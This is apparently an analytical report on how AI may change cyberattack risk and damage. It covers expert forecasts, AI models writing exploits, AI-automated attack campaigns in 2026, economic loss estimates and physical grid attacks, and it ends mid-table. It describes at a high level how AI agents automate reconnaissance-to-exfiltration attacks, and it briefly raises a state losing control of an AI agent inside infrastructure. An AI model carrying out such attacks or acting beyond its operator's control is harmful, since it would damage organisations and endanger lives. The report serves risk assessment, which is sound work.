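Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate how AI would change the risk. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, and only four of them were experts.

Respondents considered a scenario in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The AI is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and has no safeguards against misuse. The table shows the median answers for 2026 from the first wave.

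| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, with no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage in the AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

So the chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold.

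The ratios are more believable than the dollar figures. Two billion-dollar worms between 2009 and 2025 imply an average loss of about $1 billion a year. The respondents' starting points are at least ten times higher, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. Their model, which multiplies the chance of a first major worm by its likely damage, gives an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

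The sample is also very small. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. The experts disagreed strongly, especially about how willing states would be to release a worm. The median expert in the second wave gave a lone professional hacker with an elite exploit about a 0% chance of completing the other steps in making a worm. If that is right, AI help with exploits alone would achieve little, and the scenario is dangerous mainly because the same AI could help with the other steps.

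The model uses the same range of damage with and without AI, so all the extra risk it estimates comes from worms becoming more likely. Halstead and Righetti suggest that AI could also make a worm more damaging by removing the kind of mistakes that crippled WannaCry, finding flaws for which no patch exists, or helping people who want indiscriminate destruction instead of money or a military advantage. The model does not quantify these effects.

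### Exploit writing since Claude Mythos

The survey is already out of date in an important way, because its last responses came in when AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the scenario's level of ability in 2029 or 2030, and the median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 (the report's summary and main text differ by a year).

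Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. In tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti say the survey's dates now look conservative.

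None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest needed no action from the victim and gave complete remote control, but it worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on only a small fraction of servers. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced these results, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, and the public version, Fable, had strong cyber safeguards.

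On 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in.

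By late 2026, the best models can quickly write large numbers of working exploits for widely used software. It is less clear whether an ordinary hacker with an open model could produce an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet the scenario's conditions if anyone could download it without safeguards. The timing probably depends on how soon open models catch up with the best ones, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

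### The automated attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers did not immediately use these abilities on a large scale. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

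Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to automated hacking tools combined with cheap AI, either from open models or from illegal resellers. Security teams originally developed such hacking tools to test their own defences. The agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use later.

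The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, warns of AI-automated attack campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments, police and other critical infrastructure. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI.) AI tools automate stages of the attack, from surveying a target to stealing its data. They can quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator control.

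The FBI named no victims or culprits. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements include no count of attacks or estimate of losses, so they do not show whether the total damage has doubled or barely changed.

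### More attacks and worse attacks

The autumn campaigns are good evidence that attacks have become more frequent and cheaper to carry out, but much weaker evidence that the worst attacks have become more severe. The official descriptions report many separate break-ins. A worm that closes a hundred companies on the same morning is different from a hundred separate break-ins, because the companies compete for the same repair specialists and their suppliers and customers fail at the same time.

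The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but probably won't change their goals. Most criminals want money, and a worm that shuts down half the economy is a bad way to make money because it attracts too much attention. In 2008, a Ukrainian cybercrime group released a worm called Conficker, which infected about 10 million computers. It spread so widely that the group never dared to use it for a major attack.

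More frequent attacks can still make a disaster more likely, even if they make it no worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out of control. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 10% with 1,000 attacks and about 39% with 5,000. The danger of losing control is real, since much of NotPetya's cost may have come from damage that the attackers did not intend.

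AI could also increase the damage from each attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combined the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the harm from each success. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models. For instance, AI may let a gang attack a larger and better-defended company than it could before. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the estimates come partly from language models playing the role of experts. Their work gives reason to doubt that AI affects only the number of attacks, but it doesn't reliably measure how much worse attacks will get.

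The NCSC also seems to expect more serious attacks. Its press release *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

The same AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the company that wrote the software. There is a good argument that this favours defenders in the long run. A company can search its code and remove flaws before release, when no attacker has had a chance to use them, and fewer weaknesses remain as new software replaces old. If AI systems tend to find the same flaws, a defender's fix is also more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker was about to exploit. Halstead and Righetti think these benefits could begin six to twelve months after a new AI tool appears, because large software companies release major updates about once a year.

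AI is already helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Horne, who said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. There is a precedent from the early 2000s, when a series of worms pushed Microsoft to make security improvements that largely ended such attacks.

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, and NotPetya struck after 105 days. AI can speed up the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits and patches, but it does less to get a hospital to restart its computers so that a patch takes effect. Releasing a patch can also start a race between attackers writing an exploit and defenders installing the patch, as the 31-minute Windows exploit suggests.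 KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install urgent patches within hours.

Patching has become faster. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install an update. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software today, 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months. After attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days. But the unpatched machines can be a large target. If a flaw affected 400 million computers, as the one EternalBlue exploited did, and 90% of owners installed the patch, 40 million would still be vulnerable. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, about 30 million infections cause $85 billion in damage, although a worm would have more trouble finding such thinly spread victims.

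Equipment that acts on the physical world is often the slowest to be patched. Schneier describes medical devices, for example, that would lose their approval if they received a security update. Patching laptops faster does little to protect such equipment.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. One likely reason defenders are more limited is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, whereas a company that gives an agent control of its own network might cause the outage it wanted to prevent. The FBI nevertheless recommends automating basic steps, such as cutting off infected systems and cancelling stolen passwords, and having staff review them afterwards, because waiting for a person takes too long.

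Halstead and Righetti conclude that more capable AI would probably raise the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months after its release, and that the longer-term effect is unclear. That seems right for a single release. But if a much stronger model appears every few months, a new period of higher risk could begin before the last one ends, and defenders might wait a long time to gain an advantage.

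Giving defenders a head start could reduce the risk. In the GovAI survey, respondents considered a policy that would give major software companies and vetted security researchers an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that this policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, as would keeping models behind safeguards permanently. But several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, given how many flaws defenders might have to fix.

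## How digital attacks become economic losses

Much of the economic harm from a large attack falls on organisations whose own systems were not attacked, as it did with NotPetya. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shows in more detail how this happens, because company accounts, official statistics and an independent estimate all cover it.

### How a loss spreads

JLR stopped production on 1 September 2025, after hackers broke in at the end of August, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks. The loss then spread to other organisations:

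- JLR itself. Its accounts show £196 million in cyber-related costs, not counting lost sales, according to Taaffe-Maguire (2025), in *Direct cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack*. Revenue fell by nearly 25%, and the company lost £485 million in a quarter in which it had made £398 million a year earlier.
- Suppliers. They lost new orders and also had to wait for money they had already earned. In JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, the company said it was still clearing a backlog of payments to them. A small supplier can go bankrupt over a late payment even if it has plenty of orders.
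- Customers. Dealers and garages depend on JLR's central parts warehouse, which was only then returning to full operation, so some drivers may have waited longer for repairs.
- Lenders and taxpayers. teiss reports that the UK government backed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR and guaranteed most of it. If JLR had failed to repay, taxpayers would have borne much of the loss.

Insurers can cover part of the loss at any of these steps. They then pass some of it to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and to everyone who pays premiums. Insurance spreads the loss but doesn't reduce it, except when a quick payout saves a firm that would otherwise have closed.

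Adding up every organisation's losses can count the same money twice. For example, an unpaid invoice hurts the supplier but temporarily leaves the cash with JLR.

### What the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost

The best estimate of the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hack is from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that measures the impact of cyber incidents. It estimates that the hack cost the UK £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) and affected over 5,000 organisations (Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). More than half of the cost fell on JLR (City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*), and most of the total was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers (Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*).

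According to the UK's statistics office, ONS (2026), British car output fell by 29.5% in September, then rose by 9.6% in October and 25.5% in November. If August's output is 100, output in the next three months was about 70, 77 and 97. By this rough measure, the industry lost a little over half of one month's production. The Centre had expected a full recovery only in January 2026 (MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025)), so car production at least seems to have recovered somewhat sooner.

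The first official estimate was that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off September's GDP (BLM Forum's *UK growth slows as JLR cyberattack cuts into output* (2025)). The UK economy produces about £250 billion a month, so the loss was roughly £425 million. If the effect then shrank in line with the shortfall in car output, the total by the end of November was about £800 million, less than half the Centre's figure.

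Both numbers could be right because they measure different things. GDP leaves out the parts and materials an idle factory doesn't buy, and counts computer repairs as output. The £1.9 billion is probably closer to what organisations lost than to how much poorer the country became.

### Why lost revenue overstates the harm

Only part of a company's lost revenue is a loss to society, as Halstead and Righetti caution about NotPetya's cost. Suppose an attack disrupts £100 million of a carmaker's sales. Of those sales, £60 million are delayed by two months, £25 million go to a rival, and £15 million never happen. The carmaker permanently loses £40 million in sales, while society loses at most £15 million, plus the cost of the delay and the clean-up.

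The adjustment can also be too large. Rivals need spare capacity to replace the lost output, and a factory that has fallen behind has to produce more than usual to catch up. British car output had only returned to near its August level by November, so there was little sign of catching up. A sale that goes to a German carmaker instead of a British one is still a loss to Britain, though not to the world.

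The larger the event, the less lost revenue overstates the harm. If one airline's computers fail, passengers can switch to another airline, but they have no alternative when every airline runs the same faulty program. The overstatement is therefore smallest in the kind of shared failure that could become a catastrophe.

Dollar figures can also understate harm. Halstead and Righetti note that a dollar lost to NotPetya mattered more to a Ukrainian than to someone richer.

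### The CrowdStrike update

The suppliers in the JLR case depended on one large customer, whereas in July 2024 thousands of companies discovered that they depended on the same supplier, CrowdStrike. Many large organisations run its security software on most of their computers. With no attacker involved, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

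*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compares two expert estimates of the cost, $1.7 billion from the analytics firm Cyence and $5.4 billion from its competitor Parametrix. Johansmeyer prefers the lower estimate because the higher one is hard to reconcile with what insurers expected to pay. Parametrix looked only at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, so the gap may be even wider than it appears.

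These estimates work out to between $200 and $640 per crashed computer, compared with around $15,000 per NotPetya infection. The crashes probably cost less because they were easier to reverse. The update stopped computers from starting but left their data intact, and although staff had to repair many machines by hand, the repair was simple.

A malicious update sent through the same channel could have wiped the disks instead. NotPetya's developers used this method on a smaller scale when they compromised Ukrainian accounting software. In the worst Lloyd's worm scenario, the damage is $2,600 per computer. At that rate, wiping 8.5 million machines would cause about $22 billion in damage. At NotPetya's cost per infection, the total would be nearly $130 billion. That is probably too high, since costs tend to grow more slowly than the number of infected machines, but even $22 billion is at least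 four times the estimated cost of the accident.

### Large incidents in 2026

No 2026 event seems to have a credible cost estimate above those for JLR or CrowdStrike. The closest may be the attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. On 11 March, a group linked to Iran claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 of the company's systems, servers and mobile devices, and the attack reportedly disrupted its global operations (CERT-EU). If the claim is true, Stryker lost almost as many machines as WannaCry infected worldwide.

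Later in the year, hackers attacked FIFA and breached the US Air Force's main cloud platform. In November, a cyber incident led Britain's welfare department to take its benefits and pensions services offline, disrupting access for millions of people. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that experts cannot say how much attacks have increased overall because the records are too incomplete.

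The number of people affected by a breach can be uncertain. The attackers who broke into Canvas, an online learning platform, claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400.

### The yearly cost of cybercrime

Large incidents cause only part of the economic losses from digital attacks. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Of this, individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses and public bodies lose or spend about $200 billion because of attacks, and another $100 billion is spent on prevention.

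The business figure starts from a British government survey. In a year, 43% of businesses noticed a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered actual harm, and the worst incident cost each of them £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 for every business in the country, harmed or not. Then:

$726 × 3 (other incidents) × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 (public sector) × 32 (rest of the world) ≈ $180 billion

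The multiplier of 3 is a guess. The total would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if each of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected business experiences cost as much as the worst.

The figure for individuals has a similar problem. It is scaled up from a 2020 survey of Americans that covered only six types of crime. The published table lists those six types as 14% of all cybercrime, but the calculation beneath it uses 30%. With 14%, individual losses would be around $440 billion and the overall total around $740 billion, which is still inside the interval.

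Other published totals are much higher, including one in the trillions from *Cybercrime is costing the world trillions every year* (Amir, August 2026). Totals vary partly because definitions of "cybercrime" differ on whether to include online scams, stolen trade secrets or money spent on prevention. The rest of the variation comes from method, as Lukosiute and colleagues found when they reviewed 27 estimates, including three models from the research organisation RAND and a figure from the security company eSentire.

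| Estimate | Yearly total | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lukosiute and colleagues | $500 billion | Scales British and American surveys to the world |
| Losses reported to the FBI, scaled up | $70 billion to $630 billion | Depends on whether victims report 90% or 10% of losses |
| RAND, first model | $799 billion | Assumes every attack succeeds; uses data from about 50 Dutch companies |
| eSentire | $9.5 trillion | No published method |
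| RAND, second model | $10.1 trillion | Treats every asset as exposed, even a cornfield |
| RAND, third model | $22.5 trillion | Assumes every company loses as much as those with recorded incidents |

The totals in the trillions are the least reliable. The largest would be about 22% of the world's annual output. RAND's models are better read as estimates of what attackers could destroy in theory, since RAND was not trying to measure actual losses.

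Average losses per incident mislead in the same way. IBM (2026) puts the average data breach at $4.99 million. *Cyber-Attacks Cost Organizations $52,000 on Average* (Coker, 2026) reports that the insurer Hiscox puts the average attack at $52,000. The British survey's average is about $10,600, and it found that about 98,000 businesses suffered harm in a year. If each had lost IBM's average, the total would be about $490 billion, or roughly a seventh of the British economy. IBM's average may be right for the breaches the company studied, but it can't describe a typical attack. IBM and other security companies also benefit when customers think attacks are expensive.

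The $500 billion estimate could still be too low. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out deaths, stolen trade secrets and business interruption, which was most of the cost at JLR. The survey covered costs at fewer than 80 large businesses, so it could easily miss the worst losses. Its figures imply that the most disruptive attacks cost British businesses a total of about £800 million a year, but the attack on JLR alone cost more than twice that.

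However, most of the individual losses are fraud, in which criminals may simply persuade someone to send money. Much of the $500 billion is therefore not damage from breaking into or disrupting computers.

### The base-rate argument

Single cyber disasters have been small compared with other kinds of disaster, even though these totals look large. In 2025, Halstead told Transformer in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the base rate of damage "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". Halstead named NotPetya as perhaps the costliest attack ever, and said that even very large attacks usually cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

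Johansmeyer lists 24 widespread cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion over 27 years, or $13 billion a year. Natural disasters cost nearly as much in 2024 alone, at $320 billion. In 2003, the worst year for cyber events, losses were about $130 billion. Johansmeyer puts the total for events caused by states at $40 billion over 26 years (Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*).

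Johansmeyer admits that the data are poor. Many estimates come from popular articles that list the worst viruses in history, and others come from a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating. The costliest event in the data is the SoBig worm of 2003, at $73 billion, but Halstead and Righetti found that estimates of its cost in a single congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

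If the estimates are exaggerated, the true total is smaller, which strengthens the main argument. But exaggeration would weaken Johansmeyer's other claim, that cyber disasters have become much less severe since 2007, because about 82% of the total comes from 1998 to 2004, when the estimates are least reliable. Some recent estimates may also be too narrow. For example, the $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, covers its parent company's loss but not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that relied on it. The list also excludes large losses from attacks on single companies, such as the one on JLR.

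The comparison with natural disasters covers rare, widespread events. Everyday cybercrime probably costs more each year than natural disasters did in 2024, if the estimate from Lukosiute and colleagues is about right. So the base-rate argument is good evidence that past cyber disasters were manageable, but it isn't good evidence that losses from cybercrime are small.

### Rare extremes and the Lloyd's scenario

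None of the 24 events in the 27-year record cost more than $100 billion, but that doesn't rule out a much larger one. If the chance of an event above $100 billion were 2% a year, there would be a 58% chance of seeing none in 27 years. At 10% a year, that chance would be about 6%. A very high rate is therefore unlikely, but the record is too short to tell a 2% annual risk from a 0.1% risk with much confidence.

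In 2023, Lloyd's published an extreme scenario in which a major attack on financial payments disrupts economies around the world. The estimated loss is $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 0.7% of world output a year. The mechanism is plausible because nearly every business depends on payments. A long failure could stop firms from paying suppliers and staff even if their own computers still worked. Customers would also have trouble switching to a rival, because the rival would need the same payment system.

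Johansmeyer cites the scenario without giving its probability, which heavily affects how its expected loss compares with the historical average for cyber disasters. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $3.5 billion a year, well below that average. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $35 billion a year, well above it. The expected loss equals the historical average at a probability of about 0.4% a year.

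Johansmeyer gives such predictions little credence because they extrapolate far beyond anything that has happened. This is a fair criticism of the $3.5 trillion figure but a less persuasive reason to dismiss the scenario, since the size of past worms is weak evidence of how long banks could keep working without a payment system. The most important unknown is probably how quickly they could restore it. A failure of a few hours would mostly delay payments, while one of several weeks could bankrupt sound companies.

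### Insurance against shared failures

The same uncertainty makes cyber disasters hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. The expected annual loss is $100 million. If the companies fail independently, the insurer has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $200 million in a year, so it can set a price and keep a modest reserve.

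Now suppose all 1,000 use the same software and can only fail together. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need 50 times the reserve, and it would learn very little from a long run of years without losses about whether its price was right. Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes, and an insurer's model depends on where they fall.

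The think tank FDD (2026) argued to the US Treasury that private reinsurers cannot solve this problem, and proposed a separate federal programme to share the largest losses. Johansmeyer thinks such support may be premature because insurers could absorb losses like those in the historical record. They disagree largely about the rare, extreme losses. Private insurance is probably enough if future disasters resemble CrowdStrike, but it would not be enough for losses close to $3.5 trillion.

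### Whether AI changes the rate

A base rate is useful only if the future resembles the past. In the same Transformer article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that there is no database for a technology nobody has used before, so people might feel safer than they are. Halstead based his reassurance partly on how hard it was for AI to carry out a complex attack, and he gave it before Claude Mythos.

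Some former officials are much more worried. In Axios' *The Big One*, former CIA director Michael Hayden calls an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within five years. Hayden gives no estimate of the damage, so his warning is hard to compare with loss data. Kevin Mandia, who founded a security company, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because an attacker would not want to use up its best tools all at once.

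In the GovAI survey, AI help with powerful exploits raised expected damage from worms two- to fivefold. Five times the historical average of $13 billion a year is roughly $66 billion, about a fifth of the natural disaster losses of 2024. So more frequent disasters of the usual size would not change the comparison. To change it, AI would also have to make the worst events larger, for instance by helping attackers disable a payment system and its backups together.

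A much smaller change in everyday cybercrime would matter. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year in losses, enough to reach the Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe if losses are counted over a whole year. The increase might go unnoticed because the uncertainty in the total is several times larger. IBM reports that attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, 56% more than a year earlier. Those breaches cost $6 million on average, about 20% more than the average for all breaches, but this may be because attackers who use AI choose richer victims.

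Small firms could suffer most. CSIS's *Who Pays?* argues that large companies can afford strong defences and get early access to the best models, whereas an attack could bankrupt a small business.

### Economic losses from robot failures

There appears to be no comparable estimate of what robot failures cost the world each year, and no list like Johansmeyer's of the costliest events. A factory may record a broken robot as lost production, and an insurer may record a driverless car crash as a motor claim, so the lack of a total is only weak evidence that the losses are small.

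Destroying every humanoid robot sold in 2025 would have cost about $440 million, roughly a quarter of the lower estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Factory robots matter more because production depends on them. If a shared fault in its robots had stopped production at JLR for five weeks, its suppliers would have lost the same orders as they did in the cyberattack, though JLR could still have paid their invoices.

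Economic damage depends more on how many businesses stop, and for how long, than on whether code or a machine fails. At present, a software failure can stop far more businesses at once than a robot failure can, because companies in every industry share operating systems, security tools and payment networks, while most have no robots.

Robots could still cause losses this large by injuring people. At the American valuation of $14.2 million per life, the lower estimate of the CrowdStrike losses equals about 120 deaths, and the losses from the JLR attack equal about 180.

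## How digital attacks damage machines and cost lives

Code has no physical force of its own, so a digital attack can hurt people only indirectly. It can misdirect equipment that already holds energy, such as a furnace or a turbine, or cut off a service that keeps people alive, such as electricity or hospital care, and it does not need a robot to do either. Both kinds of attack have happened, though none is known to have killed nearly as many people as a large natural disaster.

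### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, though neither government has admitted this. Stuxnet reached the controllers that ran gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and changed the centrifuges' speeds until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. There were no reported deaths. Iran replaced the machines within about a year, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

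The worm also infected about 100,000 computers, by the security firm Symantec's count, but did little to most of them because its payload activated only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. A worm that wipes data, by contrast, can work on almost any vulnerable Windows computer. Two power stations may have different turbines, controllers and safety devices, so an attacker who wants to wreck a hundred plants can easily copy the code but may have to redo much of the other work for each plant.

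Stuxnet's developers also had an easier task than most military planners. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it did not matter which centrifuges broke or on what day.

### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 230,000 people for between one and six hours. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) calls this the most damaging cyberattack on a power grid so far. The evidence pointed to Russia. *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* (Knake, 2017) says staff limited the harm by going to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. More than two months after the attack, Wired reported that the distributors' control centres were still not fully working.

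A year later, hackers shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they restored power. If so, that part of the attack failed.

In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, defenders stopped a third attack that could have cut power to 2 million people. It included malware meant to slow repairs. Johansmeyer contrasts this with the physical strikes of November 2022, which left 4.5 million people without power. A German think tank found that conventional bombing had shut down 40% of the grid.

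Russia's war in Ukraine is probably the best direct comparison of digital attacks with physical weapons, and the physical weapons did far more damage. Fear of retaliation cannot explain the difference, because Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities. But Ukraine had spent years learning from earlier cyberattacks, and a less experienced country might have done worse.

### Triton and the Iranian steel mill

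In 2017, hackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is separate from the plant's operating controls and shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The malware, known as Triton, could have prevented a shutdown. A later fault or a second attack might then have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

A mistake in the malware triggered the safety system, which shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. The plant restarted after the June shutdown without anyone recognising the attack, and the hackers still had access. Investigators found the malware only after the August shutdown. No injuries were reported. In 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

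Triton is the most worrying recorded case because it targeted the equipment that prevents mass casualties. Its harmless outcome is weak evidence of how bad a competent version would have been.

In June 2022, attackers compromised the controls of a steel mill in Khuzestan, Iran, spilled molten steel and started a fire. Bahrami and colleagues, who attribute the attack to Israel, write that the hackers watched the mill's security cameras to check that the floor was clear before they acted. Nobody died, at least partly because the attackers did not want to kill anyone. Bahrami and colleagues count the attack among the very few cyberattacks that have caused physical destruction, along with Stuxnet and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill.

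More recent attacks on power systems have been less dramatic. In December 2025, hackers damaged control equipment at Polish energy sites without causing a blackout, according to *BREAKING NEWS*, a post on the developer site CoderLegion. Caracas briefly lost power during the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, which Bahrami and colleagues count as a successful use of cyber effects to support soldiers. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, says Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in the summer of 2026. The plant was apparently small, so the attack did little damage.

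### What a $100 billion blackout would take

Van der Merwe (2026), in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, starts from a level of damage and works backwards. To cost $100 billion, the Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe, an attack on the American grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The figures for Ukraine in 2015 show how large the gap is:

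100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

230,000 people × 1 to 6 hours = about 10,000 to 58,000 person-days

The hypothetical blackout is therefore between 12,000 and 73,000 times as large as the real one.

Attackers could try to cause a prolonged power outage in two ways. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then stop engineers from restoring power. Van der Merwe finds no single technical step that blocks either approach. The main limit is attackers' ability to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets.

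Coordinating an attack gets harder as the number of targets grows. A grid can keep running after losing a few power stations, so attackers need many to fail at about the same time, and they must keep their access to every site until the chosen day. Each break-in also gives someone another chance to discover the plan. If each had a hypothetical 2% chance of exposing the whole campaign, the campaign would stay secret about 90% of the time with five targets (0.98^5), but only 13% of the time with 100.

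AI could weaken this limit, because large numbers of AI agents could do work that now takes many specialists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI-driven programs could coordinate attacks on several targets at once and let individuals cause disruption that previously only governments could cause. But AI agents would still need accurate information about each site, and some of it may not be on any computer they can reach.

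### Why $10 billion attacks look easier

Van der Merwe considers attacks costing $10 billion qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to about 70 million person-days without power. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada was nearly that large, cutting off 50 million people, in many places for about 29 hours. No attacker caused it, and according to Johansmeyer it probably began with damage to one transmission line in Ohio. An attacker who started a similar cascade would not have to keep the power off for a week.

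Smaller attacks may also be more attractive to governments. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, skilled state hackers cut power to about a million American customers. They aim to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain.

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards on AI models. Before an AI could let unskilled people carry out such an attack, it would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside open conflict.

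The threat of retaliation does less to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that a state with access to critical food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. Chinese government hackers are already known to have broken into American infrastructure. Nine years before Nakasone's comments, Knake warned that even reconnaissance could break fragile control systems.

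### Lloyd's blackout scenario

The best-known estimate of losses from a grid attack is much higher. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 Lloyd's report by University of Cambridge researchers, describes a hypothetical malware attack that damages 50 generators and blacks out 15 states and Washington, DC. It leaves 93 million people without power, fewer than in van der Merwe's scenario. About half the area has power again within three days, and 90% within two weeks. Yet the estimated loss is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in an extreme version with 100 damaged generators.

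Dividing each loss by the number of person-days without power explains most of the difference.

| Blackout | Person-days without power | Loss | Loss per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
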